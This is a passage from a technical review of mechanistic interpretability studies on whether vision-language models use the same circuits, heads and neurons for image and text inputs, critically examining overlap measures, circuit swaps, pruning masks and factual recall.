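The 12 percent overlap at the query positions is the most surprising of these results. The important components there are mostly different, even though the two questions are almost identical: "How many trees are in the image?" and "How many trees are in the sequence?"

This is partly because patching misses components that behave the same on the original and counterfactual prompts. In the arithmetic, factual recall and sentiment tasks, the two prompts ask the same question, so a neuron that only processes the question's wording can't be included in either circuit. The model may well use the same components to process the question in the image and text variants.

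The remaining components are at the question tokens and carry information about the data. The 12 percent therefore measures how much the model uses the same components to gather and process information from a list and from a picture. A difference here is less surprising than a difference in how the model reads the question itself.

Layer depth may also help explain why the two circuits differ. If visual information becomes available only in late layers, as *Process then Retrieve* found in three adapter models, the heads that copy it into the question's tokens may have to be in later layers than the heads that do the same for a list. It is unknown whether this explains the difference between these particular circuits.

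The comparison is also stricter at the query positions than elsewhere, because a component has to appear at the same word to count as a match. At the data positions it can match anywhere, and there is only one answer position. Suppose one head matters at the tokens "many", "trees" and "are" when the data are a list, and at "trees", "are" and "in" when they are a picture. The same head does the same work in both variants, but its IoU is only 0.5 because two of its four positions count as differences. If the researchers had ignored position here as well, the overlap might have been higher, so the gap between 12 and 38 percent doesn't reliably show that the two variants differ more at the question's tokens.

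Some of the differences may also be accidental. If several heads carry the same information, small differences in their scores determine which ones the search includes in the circuit, so it can return different components even for the same task. Nikankin and colleagues also found that the text and image sub-circuits at the query positions can replace each other with little loss, so most of the differing components there seem to have similar functions.

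### Two sets of counting heads in a small model

In *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models*, Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) used a different method to compare the heads for counting in text and in images. They trained a very small VLM from scratch, with two layers each in its image encoder and decoder. In the image task, the model counts the black stones on a Go board that also holds white stones. In the text task, it counts how often a particular character appears in a sequence of 361 characters, one for each point on the board.

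They first trained the decoder to count up to 99 in text, then trained the whole model to count up to 49 stones while continuing the text training. As in an adapter model, the decoder could already handle text before it was trained on pictures. The small model could have reused its text-counting heads for the stones. It counted perfectly up to 99 in text and up to 49 on boards of stones, but got every board with 50 to 99 stones wrong.

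Pang and colleagues found the heads that mattered by disabling heads one after another, from the top layer down, and keeping the smallest set that preserved the model's accuracy. Unlike attribution patching, this measures the effect on the answers directly. In 73.58 percent of 6,400 cases, the sets for the image and text tasks shared no heads. They conclude that the model has no common counting circuit and runs a different sub-program for each kind of input.

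That conclusion should also be compared with chance, because small sets of heads often have none in common by accident, even in a two-layer decoder with few heads. If the decoder had 24 heads, two random sets of three would share none 66 percent of the time, and two random sets of two would share none 84 percent of the time. At such sizes, 73.58 percent is roughly what unrelated sets would produce. That would still be evidence against a dedicated set of counting heads that serves both tasks, but it would not show that training had made the two sets separate.

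Disabling heads in a fixed order can also hide overlap. If heads A and B can each perform the task alone, the result depends on which one the procedure reaches first and whether the remaining heads can compensate for its loss. The procedure might keep A for text and B for images even though the intact model uses both heads for both tasks. Pang and colleagues also tested the much larger Qwen3-VL-32B, but they compared its errors on the two tasks instead of its heads. Their head counts agree with the low overlap in the three larger models but add little evidence because they come from such a small network.

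## Swapping circuit parts between image and text

Two circuits may perform the same functions even if they share few components. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues swapped parts between the text and image circuits and measured how well the hybrids performed. Hybrids with a swapped query or answer part did almost as well as the intact circuits, but those with a swapped data part did no better than circuits with random components in that position. The researchers conclude that the two circuits mostly perform the same functions with different components. Other explanations also fit the results, and the study lacks a control that would help to choose between them.

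### One swap, step by step

The text circuit has three sub-circuits, T_D (data positions), T_Q (query positions) and T_A (answer position). The corresponding sub-circuits of the image circuit are I_D, I_Q and I_A. For example, we might ask whether I_Q can replace T_Q when the model counts the trees in "book tree book cup cup ball tree".

The swap is a faithfulness test with one part of the circuit exchanged. The researchers run the model on this list, with a list of three trees as the counterfactual. They leave T_D and T_A intact as before, but leave I_Q intact instead of T_Q. If a head belongs to I_Q at the word "many" in the question about the picture, they leave it intact at "many" in the question about the list. They overwrite the components of T_Q that don't also belong to I_Q.

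The numbers in this example are invented.

| Components left intact | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All | +3.0 | 1.00 |
| Text circuit | +2.1 | 0.85 |
| Text circuit with the image circuit's query part | +1.8 | 0.80 |
| Text circuit with a random query part | −0.6 | 0.40 |
| None | −3.0 | 0.00 |

The two rows around the hybrid's score of 0.80 give the bounds for interpreting it. The upper bound is 0.85, the score of the intact text circuit. The lower bound comes from a hybrid whose query part has the right size but consists of random components. This hybrid still scores 0.40 because T_D and T_A are intact and some information passes directly from the list to the last token. Rescaled between these bounds, the swap scores (0.80 − 0.40) / (0.85 − 0.40), or about 0.89.

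Nikankin and colleagues also do the reverse, putting the text circuit's query part into the image circuit, and average the two results. Before rescaling, the score for the query positions is

½ · [ F(T_D ∪ I*_Q ∪ T_A, text) + F(I_D ∪ T*_Q ∪ I_A, image) ]

F(c, text) is the faithfulness of circuit c on the text prompts, and F(c, image) is the same measure on the image prompts. The asterisk again marks a sub-circuit whose positions the researchers mapped to those of the other variant.

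The swap changes only which heads and neurons the researchers leave intact when the model runs on the list. These components compute their outputs from the list as usual, so no activation from a picture enters the run. A successful swap therefore shows that components found with pictures can also carry the count from a list. It doesn't show that they carry it in the same form, since a head might write one vector for two trees in a list and a very different one for two trees in a picture. Testing that would require copying vectors from one run into the other, as researchers have done with task vectors.

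### Results at the three positions

Swapping the query or answer sub-circuits had little effect on faithfulness in any of the three models or five tasks. Each score averages the two swap directions, so a score close to the upper bound means that both directions worked. The image circuits are mostly larger, so their sub-circuits might work on text just because they contain enough of the components the text task needs. But that can't explain why the text sub-circuits, which are probably smaller, also worked on images.

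Swapping the data sub-circuits reduced faithfulness on every task to the random baseline set by hybrids with random data parts. This happened even though the swap left components intact in more places than the search had selected. As in the overlap measurement, the researchers ignored position, so if a head mattered at any word of the list, they left it intact at every patch of the picture, and vice versa.

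Nikankin and colleagues infer that the data sub-circuits implement "completely different functionality", which is more than the test can establish. A data sub-circuit spans many layers, and a hybrid fails if it lacks any essential step. For example, the text circuit for arithmetic has no components for reading digits from a picture, so the swap would fail even if the model then processed the digits in the same way in both variants. Exchanging only the later layers of the data sub-circuits could show whether they share any steps.

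*Who Wins the Conflict?* (Cho, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with text and speech in two audio language models, Qwen2-Audio-7B and Ultravox. The data were short statements, such as "Stoppard has been married three times", given as text or synthesised speech, and the model had to choose between two answers. As before, the query and answer parts were interchangeable, but swapping the data parts reduced performance to nearly random.

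The overlap was much higher, however, with a normalised IoU of 0.54 to 0.68 at the query positions and 0.66 to 0.89 at the answer position. Speech is closer to text than a picture is, because it presents the same words in the same order. But Cho and colleagues also used circuits of equal size for both formats (20 percent of components in Qwen2-Audio and 10 percent in Ultravox), so unequal sizes could not have lowered the scores, as they may have done for images.

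At the data positions, the text and speech circuits of Qwen2-Audio had almost nothing in common, while those of Ultravox had an IoU above 0.40. For sets of equal size, that means each set shares more than half of its components with the other. The data swap still failed in Ultravox, so two sub-circuits can share most of their components without being interchangeable. The query sub-circuits for images and text are interchangeable even though their normalised IoU is only 0.12.

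### Why the query swap might succeed

Nikankin and colleagues interpret the low overlap and successful swaps as "a form of redundancy", in which different components do similar jobs. But the components that both sub-circuits contain might account for most of the sub-circuits' effect on performance. At the average circuit sizes, a normalised IoU of 0.12 still means that the image circuit contains 44 percent of the text circuit's components. If these are the most important ones, replacing the other 56 percent would make little difference, whatever the replacements do.

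In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) found circuits for nine text tasks in GPT-2 small and ran each circuit on the other tasks. Circuit overlap had a correlation of 0.86 with faithfulness across tasks, largely because of pairs with very high or very low overlap. In the middle range, overlap was a poor guide. For example, the circuit for naming a thing's category ("diamonds, and other" leads to "gems") and the circuit for naming a capital's country had an IoU of 0.58. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The researchers attribute this difference to the category circuit's larger size, and add that some shared connections, such as the one from the input to the first MLP, matter far more than others.

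In Hanna and colleagues' experiment, most pairs with little overlap also had a faithfulness close to zero, so the successful query swaps at an overlap of 0.12 look unusual. One reason may be that they replaced the whole circuit, while Nikankin and colleagues replaced one part and left the other two intact. Another may be that the image and text query sub-circuits share a few essential components. Researchers could test this by building a hybrid circuit whose query part contains only the components found in both sub-circuits. If it performed almost as well as the intact circuit, the model would be using the same components for both formats. If it failed but a hybrid with only the image-specific components succeeded, that would be good evidence for redundancy.

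The random baseline is also quite easy to beat, because most components in a large model are neurons with little bearing on any given task. Nikankin and colleagues match their random sub-circuits to the real ones in size, but don't mention matching them by layer or by number of attention heads. A harder baseline would be a query sub-circuit from a different task, such as sentiment, placed in the circuit for counting. In five text-only models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that disabling the attention heads and MLP blocks in one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as disabling that task's own circuit. Some components seem to matter for almost everything, and a sub-circuit that contains them would beat a random one even if it had nothing to do with counting. However, the effect came mostly from the MLP blocks, and circuits made of individual neurons were more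 specific to their tasks, so this may be a smaller problem for Nikankin and colleagues.

In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag show that comparing a set of attention heads with only one random set can be misleading. They selected 12 sets of 100 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to the part of an image a question is about, and compared each with random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. In one test, they forced the heads' attention onto the correct picture in a grid of four, then onto a wrong one, and scored each set by the difference in the probability of the right answer. None of the 12 sets did significantly better than its random counterparts, whose individual scores ranged from −0.34 to +0.84. Two earlier papers on such heads each used a single random set for comparison. Because random sets vary this much, the choice of that one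 set can make almost any set of heads look important or useless.

Kadir and Sonntag instead blocked the heads from attending to the image. Blocking two of the sets lowered the probability of the right answer by about 12 percentage points more when the picture showed the thing in question than when it showed something else. Across 250 random sets, this difference averaged about zero. So the model needed these heads, even though steering them worked no better than steering random ones.

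Like steering, the circuit swap tests what a set of components can do, not what the model needs. Random sub-circuits with thousands of neurons probably vary less than sets of 100 heads, because the effects of many small parts average out. But the heads among the components could still make single draws unreliable, and Nikankin and colleagues don't say how many random draws their baseline uses.

### Many circuits for one task

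Another explanation is that the model does have redundant components, but the format doesn't affect which ones the search finds. If many different circuits can count words, two searches might return different circuits even when both use lists. Low overlap between a text circuit and an image circuit would then be partly due to chance in the search.

There is good evidence that several circuits can suffice, at least in very small networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network was small enough to test every possible circuit, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. In the final layers of a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits. They concede that these are toy models. The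 number of valid explanations fell as they trained a network on more functions at once, up to four, so a language model that has learned thousands of tasks may have fewer alternatives.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 for the name task, in which the model has to say who received something. They searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each solved the task perfectly with all other connections set to zero. The circuits shared 96 connections, an IoU of 4.1 percent. Random sets of these sizes would have an IoU of about 2 percent.

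Chen and colleagues distinguish this from backup heads, which take over when another head fails, and argue that several mechanisms coexist in the model's normal operation. But when they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to 46 percent, slightly below the 50 percent expected from guessing between two names. The remaining network still contained 93 percent of the second circuit's connections, so if that circuit were a spare copy running alongside the first, accuracy should have stayed higher. Either the few shared connections are essential to this pair, or the second circuit works properly only when the rest of the network is switched off. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does offer other evidence for parallel mechanisms, citing earlier work on Llama-2 7B in which several circuits produced the answer at the same time.

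The penalty also makes this search very different from the one for the image and text circuits. Its result shows that a circuit with little overlap exists, but not that an ordinary search would find it. Attribution patching doesn't have to choose between equivalent components, because it keeps every component with a high enough score. Suppose 100 heads do the same job and the cut-off leaves room for 50. If their scores differ consistently, two searches return the same 50 heads. The searches return random halves only if the scores are so close that noise determines the ranking. The two halves would then share about 25 of the 75 heads they cover together, an IoU of 0.33.

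Redundancy can produce such near-ties. When either of two heads can supply the count, patching one changes little because the other still supplies it. Both heads then get low scores, and small differences between prompts can determine which one is included in the circuit, so the amount of noise in the search matters.

### Two searches within one format

Nikankin and colleagues report no control that compares two circuits from the same format, such as text circuits found from different halves of the lists, or circuits found with differently worded questions. If two text circuits had a normalised IoU of 0.9 at the query positions, the 0.12 between text and image circuits would be a large drop. If two text circuits also scored near 0.12, the text-image score wouldn't show any difference between formats.

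Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) ran this control on text-only models in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the same prompts, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. Across three tasks, pairs of the resulting circuits had an average IoU of 0.56. Circuits found with reworded prompts were more alike, with an average IoU of 0.80. The researchers tentatively suggest requiring an IoU of at least 0.8 under resampling to call a circuit stable, which is well above the 0.56 in their own experiment.

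Part of this instability comes from their circuits being small. The ones listed for one of the Llama models have 3 to 33 connections, and replacing one connection in a circuit of ten lowers the IoU to 9/11, or 0.82. They also warn that unstable results don't prove that a model has several equally valid circuits, because the cause may be too few prompts or errors in the gradient estimates.

These errors can be large for a single prompt. In GPT-2 small, the estimated effect of a connection often varied between prompts by more than its average. Averaging over many prompts reduces the error. The smallest search by Nikankin and colleagues, for sentiment in Gemma 3's text variant, used about 166 prompts. If a component's score had a standard deviation equal to its mean, the average over 166 prompts would have a standard error of about 8 percent of the mean (1/√166). That is enough to move components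 near the cut-off in or out of the circuit, but not those with much higher scores.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) provides the closest available control. It studied how Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B rate sentences. Gemma-3-12B is also one of the three VLMs in the swap experiment, and the circuits in both studies are position-aware. Circuits from two halves of the same data had an IoU of 65 to 80 percent. Rewording the instruction made about as much difference as changing the data. Renaming the labels in the prompt, which hardly changes the task, lowered the IoU by a further 10 to 25 points, in one case to about the level between different rating tasks.

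Only the last four rows of the table below are normalised for chance. The figures for *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* are converted from the number of heads shared by two top-100 lists.

| Difference between the two searches | Units | IoU | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampled text prompts | Connections | 0.56 | Méloux and colleagues |
| Reworded text prompts | Connections | 0.80 | Méloux and colleagues |
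| Two halves of the text data | Connections, by position | 0.65–0.80 | *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* |
| Two related text tasks | Connections, by position | 0.24–0.49 | *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* |
| Two halves of the image data | Heads | 0.92–0.98 | *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* |
| Two kinds of question about images | Heads | 0.38 | *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* |
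| Text and speech, query positions | Heads and neurons | 0.54–0.68 | Cho and colleagues |
| Text and speech, answer position | Heads and neurons | 0.66–0.89 | Cho and colleagues |
| Text and images, query positions | Heads and neurons | 0.12 | Nikankin and colleagues |
| Text and images, answer position | Heads and neurons | 0.38 | Nikankin and colleagues |

On these figures, noise from the choice of prompts seems too small to explain an overlap of 0.12, which is lower even than the overlap between different text tasks in the same kind of position-aware circuit. The 0.38 at the answer position is harder to interpret. Kadir and Sonntag got the same figure when they compared two questions about images, "What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?" and "Find the truck." But these questions pose different tasks, and they ranked the heads by where they attend, not by their effect on the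 answer. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) compared two styles of prompt for the same text task and found that 73 percent of the heads associated with the task were the same.

None of these controls includes single neurons, which make up half of the image-text score. Neurons may be much less stable than heads. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of neurons varied a lot between individual examples of one task, while circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were fairly consistent. Averaging over many prompts should remove some of this variation, but it is unclear how much. If two halves of the text data gave an IoU of 0.8 for heads and 0.3 for neurons, the combined score within text would be 0.55, and an image-text score of 0.38 would be about 70 percent of that.

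Running one circuit search on a mixture of lists and pictures would be a poor substitute for the control. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that a search in Llama-3.1-8B on an equal mixture of two different text tasks produced a circuit that was faithful to both, although neither task's own circuit was. A circuit found from lists and pictures together could likewise work for both but contain two separate mechanisms.

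No one appears to have compared two same-format circuits of this kind in a VLM, counting heads and neurons at each position. The existing counting data would be enough for a first attempt. Nikankin and colleagues used three quarters of their 1,524 lists for the search, so splitting that portion in two would give about 570 lists per half. The same split of up to 383 pictures would give about 140 per half. Swapping the query parts of two text circuits would also give a better upper bound than the intact circuit, because it would include any loss from replacing one valid set of components with another.

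## Overlap of weights and neurons

Nikankin and colleagues found little overlap between the components that affect a model's answers on lists and those that affect its answers on pictures. Other researchers have measured which weights or neurons are active when a model processes images or text, usually without regard to token position. Several report overlaps between 0.6 and 0.75. The results differ partly because of how these researchers selected the weights and neurons, and partly because a component can be very active without affecting the answer.

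### Pruning masks in frozen language models

In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) gave images, video and audio to language models that had learned only from text. They froze each language model (OPT, Llama 2 or Vicuna, all with about 7 billion parameters) and trained only a small mapping module between the encoder and the language model, as in the first stage of LLaVA's training.

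To find the weights that each dataset activates, they used Wanda, a method for shrinking models by removing weights. The weight W_ij multiplies input j and adds the product to output i. Its Wanda score is

S_ij = |W_ij| · ‖x_j‖

where ‖x_j‖ measures how large input j is over all tokens in a few hundred sample prompts. A pruning mask keeps the weights with the highest scores and sets the others to zero. Shukor and Cord made masks that remove 30 percent of the weights and masks that remove 50 percent. For datasets of questions about pictures, they calculated the scores from the visual tokens alone, without the questions.

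They then compared masks from different datasets by their IoU but don't say which of the two mask sizes their main figures are for. The IoU expected by chance is 0.54 for masks that keep 70 percent of the weights and 0.33 for masks that keep 50 percent, so the table corrects for chance with both baselines, using the same method as for circuits.

| Masks compared | IoU | Normalised, if masks keep 70% | Normalised, if masks keep 50% |
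|---|---|---|---|
| Separate mapping modules: images and images | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Separate mapping modules: images and audio | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.51 |
| Separate mapping modules: images and text | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| One mapping module: images and images | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| One mapping module: text and text | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| One mapping module: images and text | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.40 |

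If the masks keep 70 percent of the weights, an IoU of 0.65 means that 55 percent of all weights are in both masks, compared with the 49 percent expected by chance. The overlap between images and text is then greater than chance, but by much less than the IoU alone suggests.

In the first three rows, two image datasets overlap little more than images and text do. But Shukor and Cord trained a separate mapping module for each dataset there, so the two image datasets reach the language model as differently encoded vectors, which could hide an effect of format. The last three rows are for versions of LLaVA-1.5, in which one mapping module handles all the images. There, two image datasets have an IoU of about 0.95, while images and text have only about 0.6. These rows include the same-format comparison that the circuit experiments lack, and they show that format clearly affects which weights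 are active.

The Wanda score also makes masks more alike than the activations behind them, because the score includes the weight's size, which is the same for every input. The next table gives an invented example with four weights, where each mask keeps two.

| Weight | Size | Input norm, images | Input norm, text | Score, images | Score, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1 | 4 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
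| B | 0.60 | 2 | 3 | 1.20 | 1.80 |
| C | 0.10 | 3 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| D | 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

Both masks keep A and B, so their IoU is 1, although the inputs that are largest for images are smallest for text. The effect can be large in a real model too. If the weights are normally distributed around zero, and the input norms for images and text vary independently, typically by a factor of about 1.6 either way, two masks that each keep half of the weights would have an IoU of about 0.64. Random masks are therefore too low a baseline. A better baseline would shuffle the input norms and keep the weights fixed.

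Shukor and Cord also exchanged masks between datasets. With 30 percent of the weights removed, a language model that writes captions for pictures, video or audio did only slightly worse with a mask made from another format, even one made from captions alone. This is a much weaker test than the successful swaps of query and answer sub-circuits. A circuit has to work with perhaps a tenth of the components, while these masks leave most of the network in place and mainly remove weights that are small or have small inputs. Exchanging masks reduced performance more when the researchers removed half of the weights.

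Their best evidence for a common core is a mask that keeps only the weights found in the masks of many datasets. It removed about half of OPT's weights, yet the model did nearly as well as with a mask made for the task, especially on questions about pictures. The model did much better than with a random mask or one based on weight size alone, so the activations contribute something that the datasets have in common.

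### Neurons in a language model and a VLM

*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models instead of two input formats in one model. In each pair, a text-only model solved written school maths problems from GSM8K, and a VLM solved geometry problems with diagrams from Geo3K. The researchers then looked for the neurons that both models used.

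A neuron here is any row or column of the matrices in an MLP, or of the query, key and value matrices, which determine which positions an attention head attends to and what it copies. This definition covers more than the MLP neurons that make up circuits. A neuron is active if setting it to zero changes the output of its own layer by more than a threshold. The final list includes only neurons that are active on every problem in the set.

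| VLM | Text-only model | Neurons in both | Share of all selected neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4,703 | 74.5% |
| Idefics3-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,069 | 71.5% |
| Intern2.5-VL-4B | Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | 2,967 | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-GRPO-3B | 2,645 | 68.3% |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | DeepSeek-LLaMA3-8B | 5,146 | 48.0% |

Cui and colleagues don't report how much overlap to expect by chance, but chance can't explain these figures. Most of the neurons they found are in the key matrices, and the 7B Qwen2.5 models have 14,336 key neurons (512 in each of 28 layers). If all the selected neurons were key neurons, random sets of the same sizes would have an IoU of about 0.24, far below 0.745.

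A common origin is a more likely explanation. Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen2.5-Math were both developed from Qwen2.5 language models, so they probably inherited many of the same strongly active neurons. Much of the VLM's input was also text, since it received the written problem and its own worked solution along with the diagram. A neuron that responds to equations or full stops could meet the criterion in both models without processing the diagram. Requiring a neuron to be active on every problem favours such general neurons, and some of those Cui and colleagues examined do respond to brackets, function words or the ends of sentences.

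Cui and colleagues also tested whether three VLMs need the common neurons by setting them to zero. Every score fell to zero. Removing equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers and matrices did less damage. For example, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for step-by-step answers on MathVista, a test of maths with pictures, from 48.8 to 36.4. They conclude that the common neurons are necessary for multi-step inference and specific to it.

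The experiment supports the claim that the neurons are necessary, but not that they are specific to inference. Scores also fell to zero on POPE, which asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Guessing should get some of those right, so the damaged models probably stopped giving usable answers. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) reports a similar failure in LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. Disabling selected MLP neurons in the language model made it collapse completely, while damaging the image encoder left the output fluent but less accurate about the picture. Neurons that a model needs to produce any text will appear in a comparison of any two models that generate text.

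Cui and colleagues' last experiment is better evidence that some mathematical ability carries over from text to pictures. They compressed the differences between the text model's weights and the VLM's, then added part of the result to the VLM, but only at the common neurons. On MathVista problems, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for its solutions from 37.5 to 42.1, but LLaVA-Next's only from 36.0 to 36.2. They didn't make the same change at an equal number of random neurons, so the gain may not depend on the common ones.

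### Neurons that respond to one format

Other researchers have looked for neurons that are active on only one kind of input. *MINER* (2024) adds up each neuron's importance over the tokens of one modality and selects the neurons with the highest totals. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, classified all 352,256 MLP neurons in LLaVA-1.5 7B. They ran the model on 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions and, for each neuron, took the 50 examples on which it was most active. They counted a neuron as clearly visual if, in at least 80 percent of these examples, it was highly active on several visual tokens but not on the text.

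By this standard, about 5.4 percent of the neurons were visual, 14.2 percent were text neurons and 5.5 percent were multimodal, meaning highly active on both. Another 5.7 percent were highly active on neither. The remaining 69 percent or so were neither clearly specialised nor clearly common to both formats. Visual and text neurons were most frequent in early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in late ones. Circuit overlap is likewise highest at the last token, although that is a matter of token position, not layer depth.

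One multimodal neuron was active on image patches that showed doughnuts and on the word "doughnuts" in the description. This suggests that the neuron represents a concept common to images and text, but the picture and the description were in the same prompt, so attention heads may have already copied information from the patches to the word's position. To test whether the neuron responds to the word itself, the researchers would have to give the model the description without the picture.

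Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, did use separate prompts. They asked the same factual question with only the name of a person or thing, with only a picture, and with both. They scored each MLP neuron at the last token by multiplying its activation by how strongly its output vector raises the answer's logit. Unlike the other measures here, this score depends on the answer and on token position.

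In InstructBLIP, the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for the name and the 1,000 for the picture had an overlap of only 0.022. That corresponds to 20 to 45 shared neurons, depending on the definition of overlap. Two random sets would share about three, since InstructBLIP's backbone is the same size as LLaVA-1.5's. In Qwen-VL, the overlap was about 0.3. Fu and colleagues conclude that these models store facts in separate pathways for each modality.

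InstructBLIP's results make this less certain. Its neurons for the prompt with both a name and a picture had an overlap of about 0.93 with those for the picture alone, and almost none with those for the name alone. A picture may therefore change which neurons score highly even when the name already identifies the person. A prompt with the name and an unrelated picture would separate the effect of having any picture from the effect of recognising the person in it.

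### Heads that copy text

Two papers compared the attention heads used for two closely related tasks, reading words in a picture and copying words from a text, and reached opposite conclusions. *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025) reports an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.347 between the two sets of heads in Qwen2-VL-7B and calls them clearly distinct. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that the tasks shared 13 to 17 of their top 20 heads in Qwen2-VL, depending on whether the picture showed ordinary text, a table or a formula. In Qwen3-VL, they shared 13 to 15.

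The reported overlaps differ less than the conclusions drawn from them. Sharing 13 heads out of 20 corresponds to an IoU of 0.48, and sharing 17 corresponds to 0.74. If the sets in the 2025 comparison were equal in size, an IoU of 0.347 would mean that about half of each set was shared. Two random sets of 20 would share about one head at most, so both results show substantial reuse.

The 2025 comparison also found an asymmetry. The top ten heads for copying text averaged 0.47 for copying and 0.29 for reading from pictures, while the top ten heads for reading from pictures scored 0.40 for reading but only 0.01 for copying. This suggests that many copying heads also work on pictures, and that some other heads specialise in reading them.

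### Activity and effect on the answer

Shukor and Cord's image and text masks are most comparable to the circuits at the data positions, because the image scores were calculated from visual tokens alone. Yet the masks overlap more than expected by chance, while the circuits barely overlap at those positions. Both results can be correct because the masks depend on a component's activity, while the circuits depend on its effect on the answer.

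Patching misses components that behave the same on the original and counterfactual prompts, however active they are. A study of activity still counts such a neuron as shared if it is active on both lists and pictures. Conversely, patching can include a neuron in the circuit even if its activation changes only from 0.1 to 0.3, provided the answer is sensitive enough to it.

Xu and colleagues provide some direct evidence that high activity is a poor guide to importance. They removed neurons that were highly active on neither images nor text, up to 14.6 percent of the total. Accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 65.6 to 58.9 percent, and to 54.3 percent when they instead removed the same number of random neurons. Removing the seemingly inactive neurons did about 60 percent as much damage as removing random ones. Some of these neurons may not be inactive, because each neuron's activity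 is measured against its own maximum and a neuron may respond strongly to only one or two tokens.

A neuron that ranks low for one format can still influence answers in that format. Fu and colleagues changed facts in InstructBLIP by adjusting the output vectors of selected neurons. When they trained the change on picture prompts and adjusted only the top neurons for pictures, the model gave the new answer to 84.0 percent of picture prompts and 86.7 percent of text-only prompts, even though the top neurons for the two formats overlapped little. After the same procedure, LLaVA-1.5 gave the new answer to 88.5 percent of picture prompts but only 63.9 percent of text-only prompts. These results show that the picture neurons can affect answers to text, but not that the models normally rely on them to recall a fact from a name.

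Studies of activity also combine many tasks and token positions, which can produce overlap that no single task has. Suppose a model counts using neuron A for text and neuron B for images, but recalls colours using B for text and A for images. Within each task, the text and image circuits share no neurons, but if researchers pool the tasks, the overlap is complete because both formats use A and B. Pooling token positions can raise the overlap in the same way.

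## Factual recall from a name and from a photograph

Factual recall is a useful test case because researchers already know roughly how language models do it from text. They can check whether a photograph of Dennis Rodman engages the layers that recall facts about him from his written name, rather than only measuring how much the two circuits overlap. The photograph seems to engage those layers in some VLMs, but it doesn't in LLaVA-family models.

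### Recall from a name

When a text-only model processes "Consider Dennis Rodman. What sport does this athlete play?", each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the question can't affect how the model processes the name. The MLPs in the early layers therefore add many kinds of information about Rodman to the vectors at his name, perhaps including basketball, Chicago and the 1990s. In later layers, attention heads at the last token extract the fact that the question asks for.

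*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) found that the early MLPs are crucial to the enrichment step in GPT-J, a text-only model. The researchers also split the MLPs' output into the contributions of single neurons. In some cases, the largest contributions promoted concepts related to the person or thing in the prompt.

Recall from a name therefore depends on two sites: the early layers at the name's tokens, and the middle-to-late layers at the last token.

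### Recognition before recall

With a photograph, the model first has to recognise Rodman, which uses some of its layers. If it recognises him only halfway through the decoder, it has already passed the early MLPs that add facts about him, and it can't return to them while producing the same token.

Text-only models have a similar problem with questions such as "What sport did the man nicknamed The Worm play?" The model first has to work out who the man is. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that later layers often fail to use the intermediate answer even when the model has found it.

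*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) showed that models still answer factual questions less accurately from a picture than from a name, even when they recognize what is pictured. The researchers collected 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and logos, and asked each model to name what it saw. They then asked factual questions about the ones it had named correctly. LLaVA-1.5-7B named only 925 correctly, and answered 45.3 percent of the questions about them correctly when given the name and 27.6 percent when given the picture. Qwen2-VL named 3,143, with a much smaller gap of 47.6 to 43.3 percent. When the researchers asked for the spouse or parent of the person in a picture, a common mistake was to name the person in the picture, which suggests that the model had completed only the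 first step of identifying that person.

*Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* (Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter filter. It kept a question only if the model recognised the picture, answered correctly when given both the picture and the name, and failed when given an uninformative image and no name. On average, seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families then answered 84.7 percent of questions correctly from the name and 42.05 percent from the picture. The filter favours names, because the model had to answer correctly with the name in the prompt but did not have to do so with the picture alone. Even so, the models often answered incorrectly from a picture when they recognised it and knew the fact.

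### Fourteen models on a common benchmark

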